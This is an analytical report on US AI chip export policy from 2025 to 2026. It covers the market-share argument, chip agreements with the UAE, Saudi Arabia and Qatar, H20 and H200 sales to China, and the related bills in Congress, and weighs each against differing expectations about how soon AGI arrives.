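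The United States also started from a stronger position in AI than it had in 5G. No large American company had offered a complete 5G network to compete with Huawei's, so Washington was asking countries to refuse Chinese equipment and buy from European or Korean suppliers. In 2025 the United States led in data centres, chips and models, as the Action Plan pointed out. It was more at risk of losing customers because of its own restrictions than because it lacked products to sell.

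Foreign governments had also learned from 5G to be careful about depending on one country for important infrastructure. Chatham House objected that the plan sought customers rather than partners. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw a tension between publicly calling for American "dominance" and expecting allies to build on American technology, when foreign governments already worried about relying on American cloud companies. These governments had seen Washington use its economic power in trade disputes and expected it to do the same with technology. Officials add to this worry when they advertise how hard American products will be to give up.

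### What the advocates said about AGI

The market-share argument makes most sense if no country is about to gain a decisive advantage from AGI. Neither the order nor the plan's part on exports discusses AGI. Sacks did so on X on 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, writing that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints the post.

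Sacks said the pessimists had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. He countered that the leading models scored about the same on tests and that companies kept overtaking each other, which "shouldn't be possible" in a rapid take-off. He added that models were specialising in areas such as coding or mathematics instead of one becoming best at everything.

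He called the result a "Goldilocks" situation. Five American companies were competing at the frontier, so no single company or government controlled AI. Open models could do 80–90% of what the best models did for 10–20% of the cost. People still had to set the models' goals, give them context and check their work, so he thought predictions of mass unemployment were as overhyped as AGI.

This is decent evidence that no rapid take-off had begun by August 2025, but much weaker evidence that none would begin later, because a head start matters little until AI greatly speeds up AI research. If a company's model makes its research only 5% faster, a three-month lead gives it less than a week of extra progress before its rivals have the same tool. Someone who expected a take-off in 2028 could therefore have expected close competition in 2025.

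Sacks's observations also settled little about China, because all five of his frontier companies were American. They could have stayed level with each other while moving ahead of every Chinese developer, which would have given the United States a growing lead without a dominant company. Sacks himself wanted something like this. In June he had said that America needed the most computing power, ideally far more than China.

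He hedged, writing that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change" and that investment might later leave the market to a few companies. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) added that early leaders in technology can lose to companies founded later, as the first search engines lost to Google.

Krishnan was less careful, writing on X after GPT-5 came out that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now "effectively proven wrong". One disappointing release from one company could not prove that, unless "imminent" meant within a few months. A month later he told a Politico conference that the administration saw "an insurmountable lead" for the United States if it built decisively (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership*, 2025). He was speaking of infrastructure and customers, though the phrase sounds a little like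 the decisive advantage that people who expect AGI talk about. In January 2026 Sacks was still attacking pessimism about AI, calling it a "self-inflicted injury" at Davos (Fortune, 2026).

Vance's views are less clear. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In July 2025 he accepted that AI would bring problems, which he listed as privacy, consumer protection and censorship, but he criticised the Biden administration's "fear of the future". Reading the scenario evidently did not lead him to oppose selling chips abroad.

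Evidence from late 2026 supports Sacks's post less well. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reports that METR, which measures what AI can do, found that AI was roughly doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their forecasts earlier in response, and now think a superhuman AI researcher will most likely arrive in 2027. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. A doubling would turn a three-month lead into six months of work at the old pace. That is not enough for one company to leave all the others behind, particularly if they have similar tools, but the process Sacks had dismissed could now be measured.

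At a G20 event in September 2026, Lutnick still described the worldwide success of the American AI stack as an "incredibly important part" of his job, according to Axios' *Lutnick's G20 summit flex* (2026).

### Frontier leadership and controls in the same documents

The administration sought worldwide adoption of American AI while still aiming to lead in model capabilities. In the order's opening, it says that the United States must lead in "general-purpose and frontier AI capabilities" and also ensure that other countries adopt its technology. The Action Plan begins its first part by claiming that America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world, while its introduction predicts that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

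The part of the plan that promotes exports also contains several controls. The administration described denying computing power to foreign adversaries as a matter of national security, a sentence that could have come from the Biden administration. It recommended these steps:

- Officials should explore using features on advanced chips to check that they are not in "countries of concern".
- Commerce should work with the intelligence agencies to find out where smugglers are diverting chips, and check more closely on how buyers in risky countries use them.
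- Commerce should write controls on the component systems inside chipmaking machines. Existing controls covered the main machines but left out many of their parts.
- The government should press allies to adopt matching controls. If they sold China what American companies could not, Washington should use the foreign direct product rule and "secondary tariffs" against them.

Location checks fit the market-share argument well, since a government that can locate chips after they are sold can allow more sales with less risk. IAPS had recommended that BIS use a similar measure to enforce the Diffusion Rule. The threat of tariffs fits less well, because the United States could end up pressuring the Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, while they are members of its AI alliance.

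The administration also wanted the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Intelligence agencies would collect information on foreign frontier projects. These measures make sense if officials believed that the best models differed from ordinary ones in ways that mattered for security, and counting customers would not reveal such a difference.

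One reason the plan gives for the testing is that, because America leads, the dangers in its models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will have "in the near future". This implies that America's model lead is real but short. A short lead gives the government time to prepare, and it also makes winning customers more attractive than keeping the lead. The two halves of the policy are compatible on that assumption, though the plan doesn't specify which should give way when a foreign customer and an American developer want the same chips.

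### Chips that cannot be recalled

People who think AGI may be near object to these exports mainly because a government can cancel a licence but can't easily retrieve 100,000 chips from a foreign data centre. If computing power decides who builds AGI, or who can run the most copies of it, chips sold abroad to gain market share will be in the wrong place. The host country could seize them or let a Chinese company rent them. Sullivan had the same worry about leading training runs taking place in the Gulf. Location checks would not help much, because they show where a chip is, not what it is being used for.

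The objection holds even without a full take-off. After an advance in code-breaking had alarmed governments and technology companies, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* (December 2026) that some new AI abilities could have terrifying consequences if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. In that case, a few months' warning might matter more than having many foreign customers.

Supporters of exports can reply that the United States has far more computing power than it would be selling. In defending limited sales to China, Krishnan pointed out that Elon Musk alone planned to have a million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by early 2026. The 60,000 H100s in the Malaysian example would equal 6% of that stock by number, and a smaller share of its computing power. Brookings compares spending, noting that Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while Alibaba planned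 to spend a little over $53 billion across three years. It concludes that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if computing power and a race to AGI decided everything, but that China is pursuing a different approach.

This is a good reply as long as foreign sales stay small next to American purchases. It gets weaker as the policy succeeds, because winning a large share of a growing world market means selling many chips abroad.

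Supporters can add that sold chips matter less as newer ones appear, and that a customer refused American chips might build with Huawei's, over which Washington would have no say. The first point depends heavily on when one expects AGI. A chip sold in 2025 would hardly matter if AGI arrived in 2040, but if AGI arrived in 2027, the chip would be about two generations old and probably still running. The second point depends on Huawei having enough chips to sell.

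A third answer is to keep American companies in charge of the data centres. An American operator could cut off a customer who broke the rules, unless the host government had taken over the building. The executive order required each consortium to say who would own and operate its data centres, but did not require the owner or operator to be an American company. By then officials were already negotiating over such terms in the Gulf, and Krishnan cited the agreement with the United Arab Emirates as an example of the strategy.

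## Chip agreements with the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar

The Trump administration could still bargain over chips in the Gulf after dropping the Diffusion Rule, because the 2023 licence requirements remained in force there. A Gulf government that wanted tens of thousands of advanced chips needed US approval, and the administration could ask for something in return.

In May 2025, BIS promised to replace the rule. In July 2026 its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the administration no longer intended to, according to *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis. In the Gulf, agreements with individual governments had replaced the rule's tiers.

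### The announcements of May 2025

On 15 May 2025, two days after BIS announced the rule's withdrawal, Trump and the Emirati president attended the unveiling of a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gives the main terms. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build the campus and operate it with several American companies, starting with 1 gigawatt. The computing power was for American "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies, and for other approved cloud providers. The UAE promised strict measures against diversion, and the two governments would cooperate on checking customers.

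Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the UAE agreed, in return for American chips, to cut its AI ties with China and invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

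Commerce gave the size of the campus in electricity rather than chips. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), a critical analysis in the online national-security journal Just Security, estimates that a 100-megawatt data centre holds 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At that rate, the first gigawatt would hold 350,000 chips and the whole five-gigawatt campus 1.75 million. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year for itself.

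American technology companies announced many deals in Saudi Arabia during Trump's visit. The main Saudi buyer was Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, which mentioned 600,000 chips over three years in a press release. TradeArabia's *AMD, Saudi PIF unit to set up $10bn AI Infrastructure powerhouse* (2026) describes a plan by Humain and the American chip designer AMD to invest up to $10 billion across Saudi Arabia and the United States.

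The two governments did not sign a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership until November 2025. AGSI, a Washington think tank that studies the Gulf, wrote that the partnership "encompasses the supply of advanced semiconductors", but conceded that some observers might see the visit as producing mainly agreements to make agreements.

### The licences of November 2025

The first large licences took six months to arrive. On 19 November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell product. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but does not specify them. The Diffusion Rule had set out its conditions for a validated data centre in 19 published paragraphs, which even covered windows, so outsiders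 could at least judge whether the conditions were strict enough.

Just Security blames the delay on concerns across the American government, and reports that Commerce had pressed the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), the Emirati ambassador linked the partnership to investments in American data centres, energy systems, chip factories and critical minerals.

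According to Just Security, Sheikh Tahnoun had also bought a $500 million stake, before the approvals, in a cryptocurrency business started by the families of Trump and Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. The timing brought the deals more political scrutiny, but it does not show that the purchase influenced the licences.

### How the UAE's chips compare with the old limits

Under the Diffusion Rule, the UAE would have been a middle-tier country. The rule's limits were based on computing power, so comparing them with the new licences requires converting between chip types. The table uses the rough assumption that one GB300 counts as three H100s.

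| Limit or promise | H100s | GB300s |
|---|---:|---:|
| Small-order exception, per buyer per year | 1,700 | 570 |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 50,000 | 17,000 |
| Country cap, doubled by agreement | 100,000 | 33,000 |
| One national validated end user, end of 2025 | 100,000 | 33,000 |
| One national validated end user, 2027 | 320,000 | 107,000 |
| G42's licence, November 2025 | 105,000 | 35,000 |
| G42's earlier request, per year | 300,000 | 100,000 |
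| First gigawatt of the campus | 1,050,000 | 350,000 |
| Whole campus | 5,250,000 | 1,750,000 |

G42's licence was twice the UAE's ordinary cap but close to what the Biden administration's rule would have let G42 hold at the time, if BIS had approved it as a validated end user. If each licensed chip counts as two H100s, the licence fits comfortably within that limit. If each counts as four, G42 would have had to wait until the second quarter of 2026 to hold that many. Either way, the first licence was much less of a break with the old policy than it appeared from the announcements.

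The plans for the campus went much further. Most of its capacity was for American companies, which under the rule could have placed no more than 7% of their computing power in the UAE. If electricity use is roughly proportional to computing power, these companies would have needed about 14 gigawatts of AI data centres worldwide to fill the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, and about 71 gigawatts to fill all five. The largest cloud companies might soon have reached 14 gigawatts between them, but 71 was much less likely.

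The rule would also have restricted what G42 did with its chips. A validated end user in the UAE would have needed BIS's permission for any training run above 10^26 operations. At 40% of peak speed, 105,000 H100s could perform that many operations in about four weeks. Commerce has not said publicly whether G42's licence contained a similar restriction.

### The UAE's exemption of July 2026

In July 2026 BIS went beyond licensing individual sales. It moved the UAE into a country group that includes close American allies, citing the country's military cooperation, its trade and investment, and its own export controls. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) contains the rule, which kept the licence requirement for advanced chips but exempted a list of approved recipients:

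- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, though not state-owned companies or contractors.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

They can buy an unlimited number of chips. BIS also said it would look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company. Every other company in the UAE still needs a licence or a place on the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide on a request to join it.

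G42 and Core42 will have to apply again if they do not "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define that phrase. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, which would give Washington more say over it. But G42 could have American shareholders and still keep its managers and chips in Abu Dhabi, where Emirati law applies.

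Just Security describes the result as near-unfettered access for the Emirati government and G42, and says that G42 can now buy millions of chips without the security conditions attached to earlier shipments. This is mostly right as a reading of the law, at least until April. The rule keeps the general bans on supplying weapons programmes and restricted companies. It also requires every "end user" of the exempt chips to be on the list, but a company that rents computing power over the internet may not count as an end user, since BIS had long treated cloud services as outside the export regulations.

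### Qatar's agreement of November 2026

Qatar started later. In January 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American programme to secure AI and chip supply chains. Middle East Eye's *Qatar joins US 'Pax Silica'* (2026) describes the country as racing to catch up with its neighbours. On 23 November 2026, Qatar got a "Super Intelligence (SI) Partnership".

In a deal with Qatar, the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, worth tens of billions of dollars (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, a state-owned company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. BIS will monitor compliance with the deal's conditions on physical access, remote access and customer checks. Commerce presented the deal as following a May 2025 agreement on an economic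 partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, including investment in the United States.

Commerce calls QAI a "Super Intelligence company", while Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026), a Dow Jones report, calls it an artificial-intelligence company. "Super Intelligence" here seems to be a new label for AI in general, so the name is little evidence of what officials expect from AI.

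Qatar's terms look more like the Diffusion Rule than like the UAE's exemption, which Morgan Lewis had expected to become the template for other partners. They set a fixed number of chips over a period of years, with a separate allowance for American operators. At three H100s per chip, QAI's share is equivalent to 300,000 H100s, just under the rule's 2027 limit for one validated company. Qatar negotiated its number, whereas every middle-tier country would have known its limit in advance under the rule.

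### What had arrived by December 2026

| Country | Announced | Authorised | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5-gigawatt campus | 35,000 GB300s for G42 in November 2025; no fixed limit for listed recipients since July 2026 | A "first batch" for G42, of unstated size, before July 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | 600,000 chips over three years, according to Humain | 35,000 GB300s for Humain in November 2025 | Some Blackwell chips in December 2025; AMD systems in use by August 2026 |
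| Qatar | 300,000 chips through 2028 | Commerce agreed to authorise them in November 2026 | No reported deliveries |

The war with Iran explains some of the gap. After American and Israeli air strikes on Iran began in February 2026, Iran attacked Gulf countries that host American forces. In March it damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April its armed forces threatened Stargate UAE, the campus's first gigawatt. The Straits Times reports that Emirati officials now expect to spread the later phases across the country, and are considering air defences and underground buildings. G42 said work was going to plan. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still reported that the first 200 megawatts were expected to operate in 2026.

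Saudi Arabia's progress is easier to see but small. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that AMD's systems were serving Humain's customers by the end of August. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that Humain announced another 84 megawatts of computing capacity with Nvidia in October, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer. At Just Security's ratio, 84 megawatts could support about 29,000 Blackwell chips, and the 600,000 chips in Humain's figure would need about 1.7 gigawatts.

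### Electricity and influence

Supporters of the agreements argue that American developers need more electricity than they can quickly get at home, and that the Gulf has cheap energy, capital and governments eager to build. They say an American company that runs chips in Abu Dhabi adds to its own computing power and can serve the nearly half of the world's people who live within 2,000 miles of the UAE.

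The Gulf's advantage in speed was modest even before the war. Just Security cites a model by two of its contributors in which a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months to connect in the UAE and two years in the United States. A six-month delay, 10% higher construction costs (excluding computing equipment) and war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending a year would probably make building in the UAE less profitable than in the United States. Emirati electricity is also limited, and at full size the campus could use as much as a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

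The electricity argument also covers only the chips that American companies use, so it justifies the 200,000 chips for American-run data centres in Qatar much better than the 100,000 for QAI or the licences for G42 and Humain. For those, supporters argue instead that rich countries will build AI anyway and should build it with American technology. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls this approach "Compute Diplomacy". The strongest evidence that the approach can work is the UAE's agreement to cut its AI ties with China, which an ordinary sale would not have brought.

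It is less clear how firmly chips tie these countries to the United States. MGX has increased its investment in a Paris data centre built around the French developer Mistral, and Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, has invested in a French quantum-computing firm. Just Security interprets both as attempts to keep options outside the American and Chinese systems. Aramco has since bought 49% of Humain for $2.6 billion, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026), so it now also has a large stake in the American option.

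### Chinese access and foreign control

Critics worry first about China. Just Security cites G42's reported ties to Huawei and warnings from American intelligence agencies about the UAE's wider relationship with Beijing. It argues that the July exemption made Chinese access easier because the licences it replaced had contained the limits on remote use. Mattone's *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (2026) reports the same fear in Italy, that G42's computing power could be rented to Beijing.

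Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary "inaccurate" and argued that the decision would strengthen AI security (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). He has a point, because Emirati companies had already built compliance systems for the earlier licences and would risk their place on the list by ignoring them. But these incentives are a weaker safeguard than a condition BIS can enforce. BIS addressed part of the criticism with its November 2026 limits on remote access.

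The other worry is that a foreign government would gain influence over technology that Washington regards as strategic, even if no Chinese company ever used the chips. This could happen if G42 or QAI trained a leading model or stored the weights of an American one. The government could then ask for better terms on arms or trade, and moving a gigawatt of equipment elsewhere would take a long time. Using American operators reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the buildings and power supply are still in the host country.

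### Why short timelines sharpen the dispute

The arguments for and against building data centers in the Gulf are both stronger if AGI is close. With only two or three years to go, the United States could not build many new power stations in time, so a gigawatt available early in Abu Dhabi might be worth more than a larger amount of power available later in Texas. However, the chips would then be in Abu Dhabi when computing power mattered most. A host government that could interrupt a decisive training run, or the millions of AI workers running afterwards, would have a great deal of bargaining power.

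If AGI is 20 years away, American utilities have time to catch up, and the Gulf states will replace their chips several times before then. Washington could use each replacement to renegotiate if it still required licences. The agreements would then matter mainly for trade and diplomacy, and mistakes would be easier to correct.

The small deliveries so far limit how much either side can claim about the very near future. The campus's first 200 megawatts would hold about 70,000 Blackwell chips, or 7% of the million that Musk alone planned to have by early 2026. If AGI arrived in 2027, most of the campus would not be built yet, so it could neither relieve an American power shortage nor give the UAE much leverage. The dispute matters most to people who expect AGI around 2028 to 2030, when Qatar could have all 300,000 of its chips and the UAE could have several gigawatts in operation.

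## Selling chips to China under the same argument, 2025–2026

China was the hardest case for the market-share argument. If customers stay with the technology they build on, Chinese developers should do so as much as Emirati ones, and there are far more of them. But the United States was also trying to stay ahead of those same developers. The Trump administration applied the argument to China anyway. Between July 2025 and January 2026, it agreed to let Nvidia sell two chips there, the second nearly seven times as powerful as the first by the regulators' measure.

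### The H20 and the revenue share

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. The chip was under the limits on total processing performance (TPP), so the government used criteria that TPP does not measure. The requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth (how fast data move between a chip and its memory) or the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia expected the decision to cost it up to $5.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments.

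The restriction lasted about three months. In mid-July, days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described the reversal as part of a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, and made his remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" at the same time. In August Trump confirmed that the government wanted a share of the money. Nvidia would pay 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, down from the 20% he had first asked for, and AMD would do the same for a similar chip.

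The payment did not improve security, since a chip is just as useful to a Chinese laboratory whether Nvidia keeps all of the price or 85% of it. It was also legally doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. He excluded the newer Blackwell chips and their successors. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says the decision followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang.

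### How much each decision conceded

The table compares the two chips with the best ones Nvidia and Huawei were selling at the end of 2025. The figures are based on the makers' specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,830 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
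| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | about 60,000 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s |

The B300's figure comes from its speed on 4-bit numbers, which many developers use only for inference. At 8 or 16 bits, its TPP is closer to 40,000.

Officials had a fair defence of selling the H20 to China. Huawei's chip had about five times as much computing power, so the H20 was better only in its memory. Selling it was still a real concession for inference, but it did little to help anyone train a large model.

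The same defence fails for the H200, which beats the 910C on every measure in the table, with about a third more processing performance and 50% more bandwidth. Compared with the H20, it has only 20% more bandwidth but 6.7 times the processing performance. The December decision therefore gave Chinese developers much more of the processing performance they needed for training, which the controls since 2022 had tried hardest to restrict.

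America's best chip, the B300, stayed well ahead of the H200. A Chinese company would need between two and a half and four H200s to match the processing performance of one B300, along with more electricity and networking equipment. For a company that can afford these, the main difference is cost.

### The rule of 15 January 2026

Five weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the H200 decision into the export regulations. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips for buyers in China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 would have fit under lower limits, but BIS also names AMD's MI325X, and it probably set the TPP limit at 21,000 because that chip's TPP is just under it.

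An exporter has to certify several things before BIS will consider an application on its merits:

- The sale will not delay any American customer's order for the exporter's advanced chips, or divert factory capacity from chips for the United States.
- The total TPP of that chip sent to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of what American customers have received since it went on sale.
- The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and no restricted party will use them remotely.
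- The buyer screens its own customers and has described its physical security. If it rents out the chips, it will not pass on models trained on them to anyone BIS does not know about.
- An independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment in the United States to confirm what the chips can do.

The exporter must also list any customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries who will rent the chips.

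The 50% limit prevents Nvidia from designing another chip specially for China, because a chip with no American customers, like the H20, would have a limit of zero. But the limit is fairly generous for an older chip such as the H200, since it counts every unit Americans have bought since launch, including those bought before they moved on to Blackwell. It also does not cap China's total across models.

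The supply condition protects the exporter's own customers more strictly than other companies' customers. Nvidia must certify that it will not delay its American orders. But the rule's wording on factory capacity concerns chips made by similar or more advanced processes, so it might not cover a shortage if Nvidia's H200s used up high-bandwidth memory that AMD or Google needed.

BIS applied the new policy only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and a direct shipment from there to Shanghai still faced a presumption of denial. Nvidia therefore had to bring the chips to the United States first, where the laboratory could test them and the government could collect its 25%. The charge was now an import tariff, which avoided the constitutional problem with taxing exports. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that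 this route infuriated people who wanted to keep computing power from Chinese laboratories.

The presumption of denial also stayed in place for Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. A Shanghai company could now hope for a licence to install H200s in Shanghai, but its subsidiary in Malaysia would almost certainly be refused one. BIS did not explain why it treated the Malaysian site as the greater risk, although American officials would probably find that site easier to inspect.

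The Bureau of Industry and Security says all these conditions are intended to ensure that the destination country's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. Sullivan had wanted as large a lead as possible, but a lead of any size would satisfy the bureau's January wording.

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to AsiaOne. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts the allowance at up to 100,000 chips for each company. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so one Chinese company could receive about twice the computing power that the Diffusion Rule had allotted over three years to all unvetted buyers in a country such as India or Poland.

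### Would Huawei make fewer chips?

Huang's case for selling to China rests largely on software. Most AI developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, the company's own set of tools. A laboratory that switches to Huawei has to adapt its programs and find the faults in a less mature system. Once it reports those faults and Huawei fixes them, the next laboratory can switch more easily. Huang worried that if China's developers all switched, Huawei's system would become good enough to sell around the world. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News.

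Sacks also argued that Chinese companies would spend on Huawei's chips whatever they did not spend on Nvidia's, and that Huawei could use the income to expand at home and then abroad. He preferred to let Nvidia compete for part of the market with chips that were not its best.

Nvidia profits from this reasoning, but the reasoning could still be right. It depends on Huawei selling fewer chips because Nvidia sells more. Suppose the United States has 10 units of computing power and China has 2, a ratio of five to one. If Nvidia sells China one more unit and Huawei makes one fewer as a result, the ratio does not change and the developers stay on CUDA. If Huawei makes just as many chips as before, China has 3 units and the ratio falls to 3.3 to one. If Nvidia's extra unit also came out of American supply, the ratio falls to three to one. BIS's supply condition guards against only this last outcome.

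Critics of the sales thought Huawei would make just as many chips if Nvidia sold to China. They believed that factory capacity, rather than demand, limited Huawei's output, so it could sell every chip it made despite the competition. Beijing could also tell state-owned companies to buy from Huawei regardless of what Nvidia offered. American chips would then add to China's supply while Huawei kept its customers. DeepSeek's founder had named the chip embargo as his company's main problem, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the embargo mainly helped Huawei.

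People from both parties made this argument. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, was one of about 20 former officials and experts who asked Lutnick in July 2025 to reverse the H20 decision. Sullivan objected that Trump, by allowing the H200 sales, was supplying computing power that China lacked. Amodei's objection was that American chips would improve Chinese models, which would then compete for customers everywhere. This applies more strongly to the H200 because it is much better for training.

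The software argument is stronger over a longer period. A few years of sales might well delay when Chinese developers find Huawei's tools good enough, though nobody can measure the value of that delay in advance. But the delay depends on the Chinese government letting developers keep using CUDA.

### Beijing limits the imports

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced the H20's return, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features on exported chips. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter ending in October, and a 15% share of those sales would have been about $7.5 million.

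H200 sales also began slowly. On 14 July 2026, six months after the rule, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). His statement covered Hong Kong as well, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

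Beijing then began approving some imports case by case. By 19 August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Most of the chips that the United States allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* notes that this meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run so many.

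In November, sources told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. Chinese technology companies wanted the chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes the delay to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology.

The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of Hopper chips such as the H200 to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. At roughly $24,000 a chip, a little above the price that Anthropic's figures imply for an H100, that would be about 100,000 chips. This is much more consistent with the reports of about 10,000 chips for each of several large companies than with 600,000. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the sales, or Reuters's sources gave too high a figure.

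On 17 November, Colette Kress, who was briefly running Nvidia, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and was not counting on further sales. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The January rule remained in force, so the licences were still available in principle.

Beijing's behaviour gives some support to both sides. It held back chips that Chinese companies wanted, which suggests that Chinese leaders also thought dependence on American chips mattered. But this weakens the practical case for the sales, because Washington could not make Chinese developers dependent on a product that their government rationed. The critics' fears had not come true on a large scale either. The chips known to have reached the mainland added little to China's supply, though the stock in Hong Kong could change that quickly if Beijing relented.

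### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress tried to limit the sales by law. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China and other arms-embargoed countries. The Senate included the act in its 2025 version of the annual defence bill. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators dropped it from the final bill that December. BIS's January rule kept part of the idea in its supply condition, but relied on exporters to certify that they had met it.

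Banks tried again with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which was in the Senate's next defence bill by July 2026 (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). That month Beijing objected to this and two other measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In September Senate Democrats pressed Trump over the controls while he was meeting Xi (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026).

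Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, sets out the three bills as they stood in early December:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also covers remote access.
- The Chip Security Act would tell the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
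- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, after giving their governments 150 days to adopt matching controls.

None of these bills would repeal the January rule. BIS could still license H200s case by case, but Congress would get a chance to stop each licence. The Chip Security Act might also reduce Chinese demand, given how Beijing reacted to mere talk of tracking in 2025.

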